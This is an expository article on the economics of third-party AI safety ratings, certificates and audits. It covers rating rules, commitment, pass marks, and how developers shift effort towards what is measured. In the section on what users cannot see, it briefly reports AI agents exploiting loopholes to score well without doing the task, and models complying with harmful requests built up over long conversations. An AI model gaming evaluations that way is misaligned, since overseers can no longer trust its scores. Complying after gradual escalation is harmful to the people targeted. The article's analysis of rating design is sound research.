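# Commitment and Incentives in Third-Party Rating of AI Systems

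## What a third-party AI rating is, and why its rules are published first

A third-party AI rating is a published judgement by an outside body, the *rater*, on an AI system or the company that makes it. The *developer* is the company whose system or practices the rater judges. A *user* is anyone who acts on the judgement, more often a bank choosing a chatbot supplier, an insurer, an investor or a regulator than the person typing the questions. Raters commonly announce beforehand what they will examine and how they will turn their findings into a result. The announced method for turning findings into a result is the *rating rule*, and much of the economics of rating concerns how this rule affects developers before any assessment takes place.

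### Ratings, certificates and audits

In the narrow sense, a rating places a system on a scale. A current example is the safety index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 in *Toward a safer future* (2026). Five sets of tests measure what share of harmful requests a model refuses and what share of harmless ones it answers. The score is a weighted mean of the two, with more weight on refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score. The index has no pass mark.

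A certificate gives a pass-or-fail result. One example is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025. According to Sensiba (2026), one of the accredited audit firms, the company issues a certificate after an accredited auditor reviews the code, configuration and logs and the company runs thousands of hostile prompts.

An audit is an examination and the opinion it produces. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to commission an audit every year and publish a redacted report (National Law Review, *Illinois Enacts Artificial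 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

These overlap, obviously. An AIUC-1 certificate rests partly on an audit. Where the difference does not matter, "rating" covers all of them.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a convention that classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. A company conducts a first-party audit on its own products, a contractual counterparty such as a customer conducts or commissions a second-party audit, and an "ostensibly independent" body conducts a third-party audit, usually against standards set beforehand. That independence can be in doubt because in many fields the rated company pays its rater. In AI this arrangement is called *developer-pays*, and people disagree about whether a consultant paid by the developer is really an outsider. California has tried to settle part of this by law. Mondaq's *California Establishes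 First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes a voluntary tier of private assessors with a government credential, called *independent verification organizations*, or IVOs.

### What users cannot see for themselves

Chatting with a model for an afternoon gives only limited evidence about its safety. A model may refuse a blunt harmful request and then comply when someone works up to the same request over a long conversation. This is one reason Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests can mislead, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Models also differ enormously in ways a sales demonstration would not reveal. The safety company Gray Swan measured how often models working as agents exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for one leading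 model to 62.8% for another, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The article adds that most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own testing.

Outsiders also cannot see how a company secures its model, what it runs internally and never releases, or who can stop a launch. Brundage and colleagues point out that even when a developer publishes test results, outsiders rarely learn the exact test conditions or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Economists call the result adverse selection. A careful developer pays for safety work, while a careless one makes the same claims but spends less. Without a way to tell them apart, which a rating is supposed to provide, a buyer has no reason to pay the careful developer more.

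Users respond to this sort of information. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) notes that companies often rely on public ranking platforms when choosing a model for a task, though it also cites evidence that removing a tiny fraction of the underlying votes can change which model comes first. Developers expect users to respond. The accounting-software company BlackLine, for example, announced its AIUC-1 certificate to the trade press in November 2026 (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026).

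### The order of events

Stripped down, a rating runs like this:

1. The rater publishes its rating rule.
2. The developer sees the rule and decides how much to invest in safety.
3. The rater assesses the finished system.
4. The rater publishes the result.
5. Users respond, by buying, insuring, investing, regulating or staying away.

The rule in step 1 can take many forms. *Full disclosure* publishes the exact measured quality of every system. A *pass/fail rule* reports only whether quality reaches a threshold. A *minimum standard with scores* reports exact quality above a threshold and gives every system below it the same rating (economists call this lower censorship). In each case the rater's power over the developer comes from step 5, since the rater typically cannot fine the developer or pay it a bonus. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (2024) models a market in which a product's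 price equals its expected quality given the rating, and the rater's only instrument is the design of the rating scheme.

Game theorists call a situation like this a Stackelberg game, after the German economist who in 1934 described a firm that sets its output first and rivals that adjust theirs in response. One player, the leader, moves first. The follower sees the move and picks its best reply. The leader can influence that reply without directly controlling it, by working out in advance how the follower would respond to each possible move and choosing the move whose reply it likes best.

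*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI audit this way. The auditor commits to a plan for dividing its attention among several kinds of harm. The developer, who wants to look good in the audit with little effort, then decides which harms to work on reducing. In a worked example, three kinds of harm are equally large at the outset, but the first matters three times as much to society as each of the others. When the auditor spreads its attention evenly, the developer puts 0.177 units of effort into each. When the auditor announces that most of its attention will go to the first, the developer's effort rises to 0.375 there and falls to 0.049 on each of the other two. Total harm, weighted by importance, drops by about 5%.

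These results come from mathematical models with simplifying assumptions, and nobody has observed a real developer behaving this way. But they show the mechanism, including its drawback, which is that developers shift effort away from what the auditor doesn't check. On a leaderboard, a model's rank depends on its rivals as well as its own quality, and *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) suggests that a common target may lead developers to invest in the same capabilities.

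All of this depends on the developer seeing the rule in time. A rule that the rater announces after step 2 may still inform users, but it cannot change what the developer has already spent. In practice the steps repeat because developers release new models and raters issue new editions, so a developer can also guess at the next rule from the last one. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates AI companies, carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition.

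### An example with numbers

Suppose a certificate is worth 10 to a developer, because users will pay that much extra for a model they know to be safe. Making the model safe costs 4. Users cannot check safety themselves. For simplicity, the rater charges nothing and its tests are always accurate.

If only safe models pass, the developer invests, because it nets 6 by spending 4 to collect 10, and nets 0 if it skips the work and fails.

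Now suppose the developer expects to pass whether or not it does the safety work. As long as users kept paying extra for a certified model, the developer would net 6 with the work and 10 without it, so it skips the work to save 4. But users can work this out too. If every model passes, safe or not, users learn nothing from a pass, so they won't pay extra for it and the certificate is worth 0. The developer therefore gets 0 instead of 6, and users get an unsafe model.

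The developer is better off with a strict rater and would choose one at the start if it could. It would want a lenient one only later, after skipping the work.

The price of a worthless pass falls to 0 only if users work out that it is worthless. If some of them take every certificate at face value, the pass keeps some of its price, possibly for years, and the rater can profit by skipping the work. *AI Certification* (2021) warns of this outcome: when a scheme passes applicants who do not deserve it, they can adopt its criteria symbolically without changing their practices.

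### Why a rater may go soft, and what commitment means

A rater may pass an unsafe model, even though doing so ruins its own certificate, because of the timing. A strict rule influences the developer in step 2, when the developer acts on the verdict it expects. By step 3 the developer has either spent the 4 or not, and no verdict can change that. But a refusal still has drawbacks, some of them for the rater. The developer may have a launch date to meet. If it pays the rater, it may take its business elsewhere next year, or engage in *rating shopping*, which means getting several assessments and publishing only the best.

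*Signaling With Commitment* (2023) models this temptation. A financial analyst designs a rating policy, then privately learns an asset's quality and issues a rating. The analyst gains from a favourable rating, and some naive investors take it at face value, so the analyst has a reason to exaggerate after learning the quality. A bad conscience and the risk of legal sanctions partly restrain the analyst.

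Even a rater that isn't greedy can be tempted to pass a model that misses the threshold. Suppose the model falls just short but is still safer than anything else its likely buyers would use. A "fail" would give it the same rating as the worst models on the market. A rater that cared only about those buyers' immediate interests might well pass it.

Economists have known about this problem, now usually called time inconsistency, since *Rules Rather Than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a policymaker who does what is best at each moment can get worse results than one who sticks to a rule. One of the paper's examples, retold by Marginal Revolution (2004), is the drug patent. The best policy is to promise a drugmaker a patent and then revoke it once the drug exists, but drugmakers who see this coming do not develop the drug. Another example is flood control. A government would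 rather nobody built on a flood plain and says it will not pay for dams there, but once the houses are up, it pays. Knowledge at Wharton explains that people act on an announcement, and their actions then weaken the government's reason for carrying it out.

The flood plain example is closer to a lenient rater, since in both cases somebody fails to carry out a threat. The patent example is closer to a rater that raises its threshold after the developer has spent the 4, since both take back a promised reward. Developers who expected that would not invest either, so they need to count on the rater neither relaxing its threshold nor raising it later.

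The remedy is *commitment*, which binds the rater to apply its published rule even when it would later prefer another result. Commitment can be partial. The rater's *credibility*, written χ, is the probability that the published rule, rather than outside influence, decides the result.

Two qualifications apply here. First, the line between before and after the model exists is less sharp for AI than for a drug or a house, because developers can keep changing a model before and after release. Brundage and colleagues mention safety problems that British and American government testers found before release and that developers then fixed. A bad result at step 3 can therefore still lead to some safety improvements, which gives the rater a reason to stay strict. Second, commitment makes a rule binding but not necessarily good. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026) recalls a classic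 1999 result by the economist Alessandro Lizzeri, in which an unregulated certifier can profit most from a certificate that reveals very little. Such a certifier could follow its rule perfectly and users would still learn almost nothing.

### Criteria, test items and pass mark

A rater has to fix three things in advance, and "the rules are public" can refer to any or all of them. The *criteria* are what the rater looks at and how much each part counts. The *test items* are the prompts, tasks or questions. The *pass mark* is the result a system needs to pass or to get a particular grade.

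Existing schemes fix different parts of their rules. Artificial Analysis publishes its component tests and how it combines them, and has no pass mark. The Future of Life Institute publishes its indicators and the scale that turns points into letter grades, but lets each of its seven reviewers decide how much weight to give the evidence. The auditors in Illinois will have to judge whether a developer is in "substantial compliance" with the law, a kind of pass mark that leaves room for interpretation.

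Any rule a rater leaves open gives it room to be lenient. Suppose the pass mark is 80 and a model scores 76. If the mark is not fixed, the rater can lower it to 75. If the mark is fixed but the test items are not, it can retest the model with easier prompts. If both are fixed but the weights are not, it can give more weight to the area where the model did well. A developer that expects any of these has less reason to improve the model.

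A rater can also fix part of a test in advance without publishing it. There is good reason to keep test items secret, because a developer that has the prompts can train its model on them. That would be *gaming*, effort that raises the rating without raising the quality the rating is meant to measure. The usual defence is a *hidden test set*, items that the rater keeps from developers although the scoring rule is public. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark that pairs expert-written harmful prompts with harmless counterparts, uses this defence in part. It describes its scoring openly and has released 500 of its roughly 1,010 adversarial prompts, but its leaderboard also uses a private set to prevent models from having seen the questions before. When items are secret, outsiders cannot easily check whether the rater disclosed them early or changed them for one particular model.

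## How the rating scale affects investment in safety

A rater that always applies its published rule still has to decide how much of its findings to publish. Artificial Analysis publishes exact scores, whereas AIUC-1 gives a pass or a fail. A buyer choosing between two models would usually want the exact scores. But the scale also affects how much developers spend on safety, and a cruder scale can encourage them to spend more. This is easiest to see if we assume, for now, that the rater keeps its word and measures quality without error.

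### Full disclosure against a pass mark

Peiran Xiao studies this problem in *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings*. Each developer has an ability, θ, which it knows and the rater does not. It chooses the safety of its system, q, at a cost of c(q)/θ, so a developer with higher ability spends less to reach the same level of safety. As before, users pay a price equal to the quality they expect given the rating. They pay nothing for an unrated system because they assume it has the lowest possible quality.

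Suppose c(q) = q²/2 and developers' ability θ is uniformly distributed from 1 to 2. Under full disclosure, a developer that produces quality q earns q − q²/(2θ). Its marginal revenue from quality is 1 and its marginal cost is q/θ, so it chooses q = θ. Quality therefore ranges from 1 for the least able developer to 2 for the most able, with a mean of 1.5.

Under a pass/fail rule with a threshold q0, no developer goes beyond q0, because users can't tell higher quality from q0, and developers who expect to fail invest nothing. A pass is therefore worth q0 and a fail is worth 0. It is worth investing enough to pass if q0 is at least q0²/2θ, or equivalently if θ ≥ q0/2. With a threshold of 2, every developer meets this condition and chooses exactly 2, so mean quality is a third higher than under full disclosure.

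With a pass mark of 2, the most able developer chooses the same quality as under full disclosure. The weakest developer doubles its quality, and its profit falls from 0.5 to 0. Under full disclosure, it could stop at a quality of 1 and earn 1 before costs. With the pass mark, it earns nothing unless it reaches 2, and the revenue from doing so just covers its costs.

A higher threshold is too demanding for some developers. At 2.4, the fifth of developers with ability below 1.2 give up. The rest choose 2.4, so the mean is 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92. The table includes a few more thresholds and the results for a minimum standard with scores.

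| Threshold | Share of developers that give up | Mean quality, pass/fail | Mean quality, minimum standard with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | none | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| 1.5 | none | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| 2.0 | none | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 3.0 | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Under a pass/fail rule, a pass mark that is too low weakens the incentive to invest. At 1.2, every developer does only enough to pass, and the result is worse than full disclosure. If the rater publishes scores above the threshold, the abler developers invest as much as they would have without the threshold. So a rater that doesn't know how able developers are, which must be the usual situation in AI, has a reason to prefer a minimum standard with scores. This standard doesn't protect against setting the threshold too high, though.

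At 2.4 the mean is still well above 1.5, but a fifth of developers now spend nothing on safety, and their systems may stay on the market if the certificate is voluntary. Someone who worries mainly about the worst system would choose a threshold that every developer reaches.

Some field evidence suggests that sellers aim for the threshold. *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) studied eBay's 2016 redesign of its badge for top-rated sellers. Sellers improved on the measures the new badge highlighted, partly, the paper suggests, because a clearer threshold led them to do just enough to reach it. The best threshold seems to depend on the market. Stricter requirements helped consumers mostly in markets with more complaints, according to the American Economic Association's summary of *Raising the Bar* (2023), another eBay study. Hui, who worked on both studies, suggests that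 a ride-hailing platform might even want a lower threshold, because riders mostly need a ride and the point is to weed out the really bad drivers.

Xiao points out that the rater in this model loses nothing by keeping its word, because it cares only about quality and not about the result it announces.

### Which scale is best

No rating rule can do better than a threshold of 2 in this example, but that depends on how ability varies among developers. *Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) works out which rule is best among those that involve no chance. It treats certification as a delegation problem, in which choosing a rating rule amounts to choosing the quality levels from which developers will pick.

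Xiao starts from full disclosure and removes a small part of the scale. For example, every quality from 1.4 to just below 1.6 might get the same score as 1.4. Developers with ability between 1.4 and 1.5 then lower their quality to 1.4, since the extra work no longer raises their score. Those between 1.5 and 1.6 raise their quality to 1.6 to get a higher score. The decreases and increases are equally large, so mean quality rises if the upper group has more developers than the lower one. This trade-off disappears at the bottom of the scale. If the threshold is one that even the weakest developer will just reach, every developer with ability below it raises quality to meet it, and none gives up.

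A pass/fail rule is optimal if abler developers are at least as common as weaker ones. The best threshold may be so high that some developers give up on meeting it. Suppose ability runs from almost 0 to 1 and the share of developers below any level θ is θ², so that abler ones are more common. Xiao's formula then gives a best threshold of about 1.15, which is higher than the quality even the ablest developer would choose under full disclosure. A third of developers give up, but mean quality still rises from 0.67 to 0.77.

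If weaker developers are more common, shutting them out loses too much, so the best rule that doesn't involve chance is a minimum standard that everyone can meet, with exact scores above it. If most developers are of middling ability, with fewer at either end, Zapechelnyuk finds that some minimum standard with scores is best, though it may shut out the weakest. A pass/fail rule does equally well in this second case if the weakest developer can be induced to invest as much as the most able would on its own, which is true when ability runs from 1 to 2.

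Randomizing usually doesn't help a rater. Xiao shows that a minimum standard with scores also beats every random rule if the distribution of ability is log-concave (the logarithm of its density curves downwards, as it does for a bell curve or an even spread). Randomness helps when there are many weak developers, some very able ones and few in between. The rater then fails everyone below a minimum standard, passes the rest, and randomly chooses which of those who pass will also have their exact score published. Publication is most likely near the two ends of the scale.

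A pass without a score is worth the average quality of the systems that hold one, so a developer that only just meets the standard sometimes receives more than its system is worth. This makes meeting the standard more attractive, so the rater can raise the standard without losing any developers. Very able developers also work harder, because better quality improves their odds of having their actual score published. Developers in the middle put in less effort, so the scheme works only if there aren't many of them.

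In Xiao's worked example, the lottery allows the rater to raise the minimum standard from 0.02 to 0.038, but mean quality rises by only 0.37%. With a more extreme distribution, the gain is 10.69%. Withholding the score is also awkward for a rater that needs to look trustworthy, since outsiders couldn't easily tell whether a good rating came from the lottery or from favouritism.

### When the effort only buys the label

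In Xiao's model, every dollar that a developer spends on its rating makes its system safer. In practice, certification also involves spending that doesn't improve safety, such as on documentation and consultants. In *Labels*, Whitmeyer (2026) considers the opposite extreme, where quality is fixed and effort serves only to prove it.

Labels are then expensive because they have to be hard to get. If a better label is worth 0.5 more than the one below it, a developer just under the boundary would spend up to 0.5 to obtain it. The requirement must therefore cost that developer 0.5, or the label will stop meaning anything. Everyone above the boundary has to meet the same requirement. Whitmeyer's formula for what a boundary costs society is

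cost of a boundary = mimicry pressure × jump in private benefit.

The jump is how much more the upper label is worth to its holder. Mimicry pressure depends on how many developers are above the boundary and how much it costs them to meet the requirement. It equals the sum of the cost of a unit of effort for all developers above the boundary, weighted by their share of the population, divided by the cost of a unit for the developer exactly on the boundary.

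Suppose quality is uniformly distributed from 1 to 2, a unit of effort costs 1 divided by the developer's quality, and a label is worth the average quality of the developers who hold it. A single boundary at 1.5 creates labels worth 1.25 and 1.75, a jump of 0.5. Mimicry pressure is 0.43, and the boundary costs about 0.22 per developer. Certifying every difference in quality requires a boundary at every quality level and costs 0.40 per developer.

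Whitmeyer proves that, under fairly mild conditions, a rater that certifies every difference can always do better by giving a small group at the bottom the same label. In the example, giving the lowest tenth a single label saves almost 9% of the total cost, and no label is off by more than 0.05. Merging labels saves more at the bottom because distinctions there raise the requirements for everyone higher up. Near the top, hardly anyone is left above the boundary, so merging labels saves very little. When even small distinctions cost more than they are worth throughout the scale, the best scheme has a limited number of categories, like letter grades.

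In both models, the rater does best by giving everything at the bottom of the scale the same rating. Xiao's rater does this to make developers spend more, while Whitmeyer's does it to make them spend less. Which reason applies to an AI certificate depends on how much of the work behind it improves the system. If most of it does, some of the spending that Whitmeyer counts as saved would have made the system safer.

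### A rater that maximises its fees

Both of these raters aim to serve the public. The monopoly rater in Lizzeri's 1999 result only wants money, and it earns the most by revealing nothing about quality. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 1 to 2 and is beyond the developer's control. If users assume that an unrated system has the lowest quality, it sells for 1. The rater can then give every applicant the same certificate, which is worth the average of 1.5, and charge 0.5 for it, which every developer pays. Exact scores would earn the rater at most 0.125 per developer, because weaker developers would rather stay unrated than pay to have a low score published.

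The result depends heavily on what users assume about unrated systems. While few AI products are certified, lacking a certificate carries little stigma, so the rater cannot charge developers as much for one.

When developers can choose their quality, the rater has to reveal enough to make investing in it worthwhile, as Gian Luigi Albano and Lizzeri showed in 2001. If everyone gets the same certificate, no developer has a reason to invest, and users have no quality to pay for. But the rater also wants a share of the proceeds, so quality ends up lower than it would be if users could see it for themselves. In the example with ability from 1 to 2, a monopoly rater that can charge according to quality would set its fees so that a developer of ability θ chooses quality θ²/2. Mean quality is then 1.17, compared with 0 with no rater and 1.5 with free full disclosure.

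Saeedi and Shourideh (2026) note in *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* that Albano and Lizzeri's rater can choose any fee schedule, so fees and ratings can substitute for each other and the model doesn't single out one scale. If the rater can only give a pass/fail result and must charge everybody the same fee, its most profitable threshold in the example is 1, which earns 0.5 per developer. A threshold of 2 would maximise quality but earn at most 0.34, because the fee drives the weaker developers away. *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, which takes quality as given and lets sellers choose the test, similarly finds that simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market and that a social planner would want a higher standard.

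### When safety is partly luck

Xiao assumes that developers can hit a threshold exactly, but real developers find out how safe a model is only after training it. Saeedi and Shourideh study a market where effort only changes the odds of a good outcome, and there the case for a pass mark fails. If more effort shifts the whole range of outcomes upwards, no rating scale makes developers try harder than full disclosure does.

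In a simple example, equally able developers produce quality equal to their effort plus a normally distributed random term with a standard deviation of 1, and effort a costs a²/2. They choose an effort of 1 under full disclosure but only 0.64 under the best possible pass/fail rule. Under that rule, a little more effort raises the chance of passing at a rate of about 0.4, and a pass is worth about 1.6 more than a fail, so the marginal benefit of effort is about 0.64. Users already expect the usual effort, so they attribute a pass mainly to luck.

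The answer changes again if effort affects how widely outcomes vary. Adventurous research, for example, can produce both breakthroughs and failures. Exact scoring then penalizes developers for failures that their effort made more likely, so the rater can encourage more effort by giving poor results the same rating. In one of Saeedi and Shourideh's examples, where the spread of outcomes grows in proportion to effort, giving the lowest 56% of results the same rating raises effort from 1 to about 1.22.

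In maintenance, unlike in adventurous research, careful work mostly prevents bad surprises, so the rater should publish poor results exactly and put all the good ones in a single top category. Much AI safety work seems closer to maintenance, because it consists of finding rare failures before users do. If that is right, the best scale for AI would be the reverse of a minimum standard with scores, giving exact scores only to results below the threshold.

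A pass mark works better when there is error in the test than when there is luck in the product. In the earlier example, developers have abilities from 1 to 2. If the test reads either 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, with equal probability, a developer that wants to be certain of passing a threshold of 2 needs a quality of 2.2. The weakest tenth give up because this isn't worth it for them, and mean quality falls from 2 to 1.98. The rater can win them back by lowering the published threshold to 1.8, but it has to know how large the error is.

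Luck also makes a pass less useful to buyers. In Xiao's model everyone who passes has the same quality, so buyers know what they are getting. When quality varies by chance, two certified products can be very different. Banerjee, Kempe and Kleinberg (2021), in *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals*, calculate that a buyer who puts two such products through the same pass/fail test will pick the worse one at least a quarter of the time, because at least half the time both pass or both fail and the buyer has to choose at random. The error falls to a sixth if one product takes an easy test that two thirds of products would pass and the other takes a hard one that only a third would. Rival AI companies seem unlikely to agree to tests of different difficulty.

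Another way to deal with luck is to rate the work instead of the outcome. eBay's redesign was partly based on this idea. It dropped most consumer reports from the criteria and added direct measures of what sellers do, such as fast shipping. Hui and colleagues explain that outcomes matter more to buyers, but sellers may stop trying if outcomes depend on things beyond their control. Rating the work has a weakness too, since a developer can do the work superficially or focus on what the test measures. The economists Camboni and Carnehl find that the best pass/fail test combines the two. An applicant passes either with a very good outcome or with an acceptable outcome and enough demonstrated effort.

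### Harms that buyers do not pay to avoid

In all these models, ratings affect investment through the price, so the results depend on buyers caring about the quality being rated. A company that buys a chatbot will pay to avoid embarrassing answers to its own customers, but it has much less reason to pay for a chatbot that refuses to help a stranger attack somebody else.

The benefit to third parties also determines whether it is worth pushing quality above the full-disclosure level. In the example with abilities from 1 to 2, buyers pay what quality is worth to them, so developers' profits equal the combined net gain to buyers and developers. Moving from full disclosure to a threshold of 2 lowers average profit from 0.75 to 0.61. If nobody else were affected, the extra safety would cost more than it was worth. The threshold is better than full disclosure only if each unit of quality is also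 worth at least 0.27 to third parties. Xiao proves a general version of this result for a rater that counts developers' costs. The more weight the rater gives those costs, the lower its best threshold, and at full weight it should publish everything.

A rating can't raise quality enough when the harms to third parties are very large. If each unit of quality is worth 1 to the buyer and 9 to everybody else, a developer should choose quality equal to ten times its ability, for a mean of 15. The best rating rule achieves a mean of 2. Closing that gap would take a user of the rating who has other reasons to act on it, such as a regulator that can keep a failing system off the market.

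The company that trains an AI model is often not the one that sells the final product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a single model provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model to answer customers. An accident, such as bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, loses the agency money or damages its reputation. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. The agencies then negotiate their fees, decide how much safety training to add, and compete for customers.

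Competition leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may invest too little, because its work makes every agency safer and its fees return only part of that benefit. Rating the provider may still not make the final product safer, because the agencies do less when the provider does more. Suppose the agencies want a total safety level of 100 and the provider supplies 30. They add 70. If a strict rating gets the provider up to 60, they add 40, and the total is still 100. The total rises only if the provider alone exceeds 100. A minimum standard for the finished product avoids this problem, although Tsoy warns that an overly strict one may lead firms to give up on the technology.

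Making the provider liable may not help either. If the law moves part of the existing accident costs from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees and nobody's investment changes. Additional liability can increase safety, but it also makes the business less profitable, and Tsoy finds that either effect can be larger.

The model covers errors that become rarer with more training data, such as bad travel advice. It explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that audits work perfectly, so it is much less informative about the dangers that most worry people who want AI companies rated.

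### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Evidence on whether public grades improve quality is easier to find outside AI. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003), the best-known study, examines restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a card showing their hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

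Each city in the county could decide whether to make restaurants display their cards, and cities adopted the requirement at different times. Jin and Leslie found no sign that the timing depended on the restaurants in a city, so they could compare restaurants that had to show a card with similar ones that didn't yet. They used inspection and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998.

The grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in 5% more than those with a B. As in the rating models, customers responded to the grade, which gave restaurants a reason to work for a better one.

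Higher scores could also mean that inspectors had become more generous now that a bad grade hurt restaurants. Jin and Leslie answered that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%, which more generous inspectors could hardly have caused. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials and commentators often cited the hospital figure.

Later research has cast doubt on that figure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more than five times as many hospital records, covering 1983 to 2009. They found that a major salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before Los Angeles introduced the grades. As the outbreak faded, illness fell sharply in Los Angeles, but it also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Applying the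 original method to those counties produced an equally large "effect" of grading. Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness had declined in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of southern California was not statistically significant.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those still stand. But without the hospital data, it is much harder to rule out that inspectors simply became more lenient. The same doubt would apply to an AI safety index whose scores rose every year, unless a measure independent of the rater's tests, such as a count of real incidents, also improved.

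*Digitizing Disclosure* describes a later experiment, run with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, that bears more directly on the choice of scale. Posting restaurants' exact hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with the others. Yelp then added a plain warning only for restaurants below the city's threshold for poor conditions, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9%, even though customers could already have got the same information from the score. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second warning.

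## How developers shift effort towards what is measured

In Xiao's model, safety is a single quantity that the rater measures. In practice, safety has many parts, and a rating covers only some. A rater might test whether a model refuses harmful requests but not how well the company protects the model against theft. If the same engineers do both jobs, rewarding one job can take their time away from the other.

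### Measured and unmeasured safety

A bonus for one task draws effort away from the others, which economists call the multitask problem. If a school pays teachers by test results, they have less reason to teach anything the test leaves out. The classic treatment, *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), uses a model of this problem to explain why an employer might pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output and its workers respond strongly to bonuses.

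In a model of AI rating, a developer puts effort m into safety work that the rater measures and effort u into safety work that it doesn't. Each unit of either kind is already worth 1 to the developer, because accidents would hurt its business. The effort costs m²/2 + u²/2 + mu/2. The last term is there because both kinds of work need the same staff, so doing more of one makes the other more expensive.

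Without a rating, the developer chooses 0.67 units each of measured and unmeasured effort. If a rating adds 0.5 to the reward for each unit of measured effort, the developer doubles its measured effort to 1.33 and halves its unmeasured effort to 0.33. Total effort and the rating both rise, but the system isn't necessarily safer. The developer gives up half a unit of unmeasured effort for each unit of measured effort it adds, so the rating does harm if a unit of unmeasured effort prevents more than twice as much damage as a unit of measured effort.

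The loss depends on how much the two jobs compete for the same staff and budgets. If they shared neither, the last term in the cost would disappear and the rating would not affect unmeasured effort. Some safety work helps with both jobs. Better logging, for example, makes failures of every kind easier to find.

This complicates the case for a demanding pass mark, because a stronger incentive to improve what the rater measures also draws more effort away from everything else. A pass mark still limits this shift, since a developer that has reached it gains nothing from further work on what is measured. If the rating in the example rewarded only reaching m = 1, unmeasured effort would fall to 0.5 instead of 0.33.

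### Dividing an auditor's attention

If a rater examines several kinds of harm but watches some more closely than others, developers can still shift effort towards those. Burnat and Davidson work out how an auditor should divide its attention when the developer knows the plan.

The auditor in their model sees only summary statistics, such as how often a screening system wrongly flags people from each of several groups. To protect the people in the data, a trusted service first adds random noise to each statistic, using a method called differential privacy. The auditor has a fixed "privacy budget" to divide among the statistics, and a larger share means less noise. It also has limited staff to follow up on what the statistics show. The game then runs as follows:

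1. The auditor announces how it will divide its privacy budget and its follow-up staff among the kinds of harm.
2. Each kind of harm gets an observability score, η, which is its share of the follow-up staff multiplied by a measure of how informative its statistic is.
3. The developer chooses how much effort to put into reducing each harm. It wants to keep down its exposure to the audit, which is the remaining harm weighted by η, plus the cost of the effort.

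In the earlier example, where the first of three equal harms counts triple, a privacy budget of ε gives a statistic an informativeness of 1 − e^(−ε). Effort m reduces a harm from 1 to e^(−m) and costs the developer m²/2. The developer adds effort until the marginal reduction in exposure, ηe^(−m), equals the marginal cost, m.

If the auditor treats all three harms alike, each gets a third of the staff and a privacy budget of 1. The observability score is a third of 0.632, or 0.21. The table compares this with the plan that favours the first harm.

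| | Even attention | Attention weighted by importance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of follow-up staff: first harm / each other harm | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.60 / 0.20 |
| Privacy budget | 1 / 1 | 2.4 / 0.3 |
| Observability score | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.55 / 0.05 |
| Developer's effort | 0.177 / 0.177 | 0.375 / 0.049 |
| Remaining harm | 0.838 / 0.838 | 0.687 / 0.952 |
| Total harm, weighted by importance | 4.191 | 3.966 |
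| Observability gap | 3.308 | 2.742 |

Burnat and Davidson's auditor tries to minimise the observability gap, which is the sum of the remaining harms, each weighted by its importance and by 1 − η. A harm therefore counts for more if the auditor watches it less. The gap doesn't measure how much harm the audit misses, because η isn't the probability of detecting a harm.

In the example, the gap falls by 17% and total harm by only 5%, for different reasons. The gap would fall to 2.732 even if the developer didn't react to the new plan, because the auditor is watching the important harm more closely. The developer's reaction raises the gap slightly, to 2.742, but is the only reason total harm falls. Total harm is therefore the better measure for someone who cares about the harm itself.

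Under the same formulas, total weighted harm falls further, to 3.73, if the auditor puts all its staff and privacy budget into the first harm, even though the developer then does nothing about the other two. This happens partly because a neglected harm in the model can't grow beyond its starting level of 1. A real developer that knew nobody was checking the other two harms might cut corners and make them worse, so it would be rash to divide a real audit this way.

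Burnat and Davidson also prove that uneven attention from an auditor can leave more total harm. Suppose a developer spends a fixed budget on reducing two equally large harms. An effort of 1 on each leaves a total harm of 0.74. If the auditor's plan instead induces efforts of 1.3 and 0.56, which cost the same, the total is 0.85, because extra effort on one harm brings diminishing returns. In this setting, the observability gap is also larger than with an even split of effort, as long as the less visible harm has at least as much weight in the gap as the more visible one.

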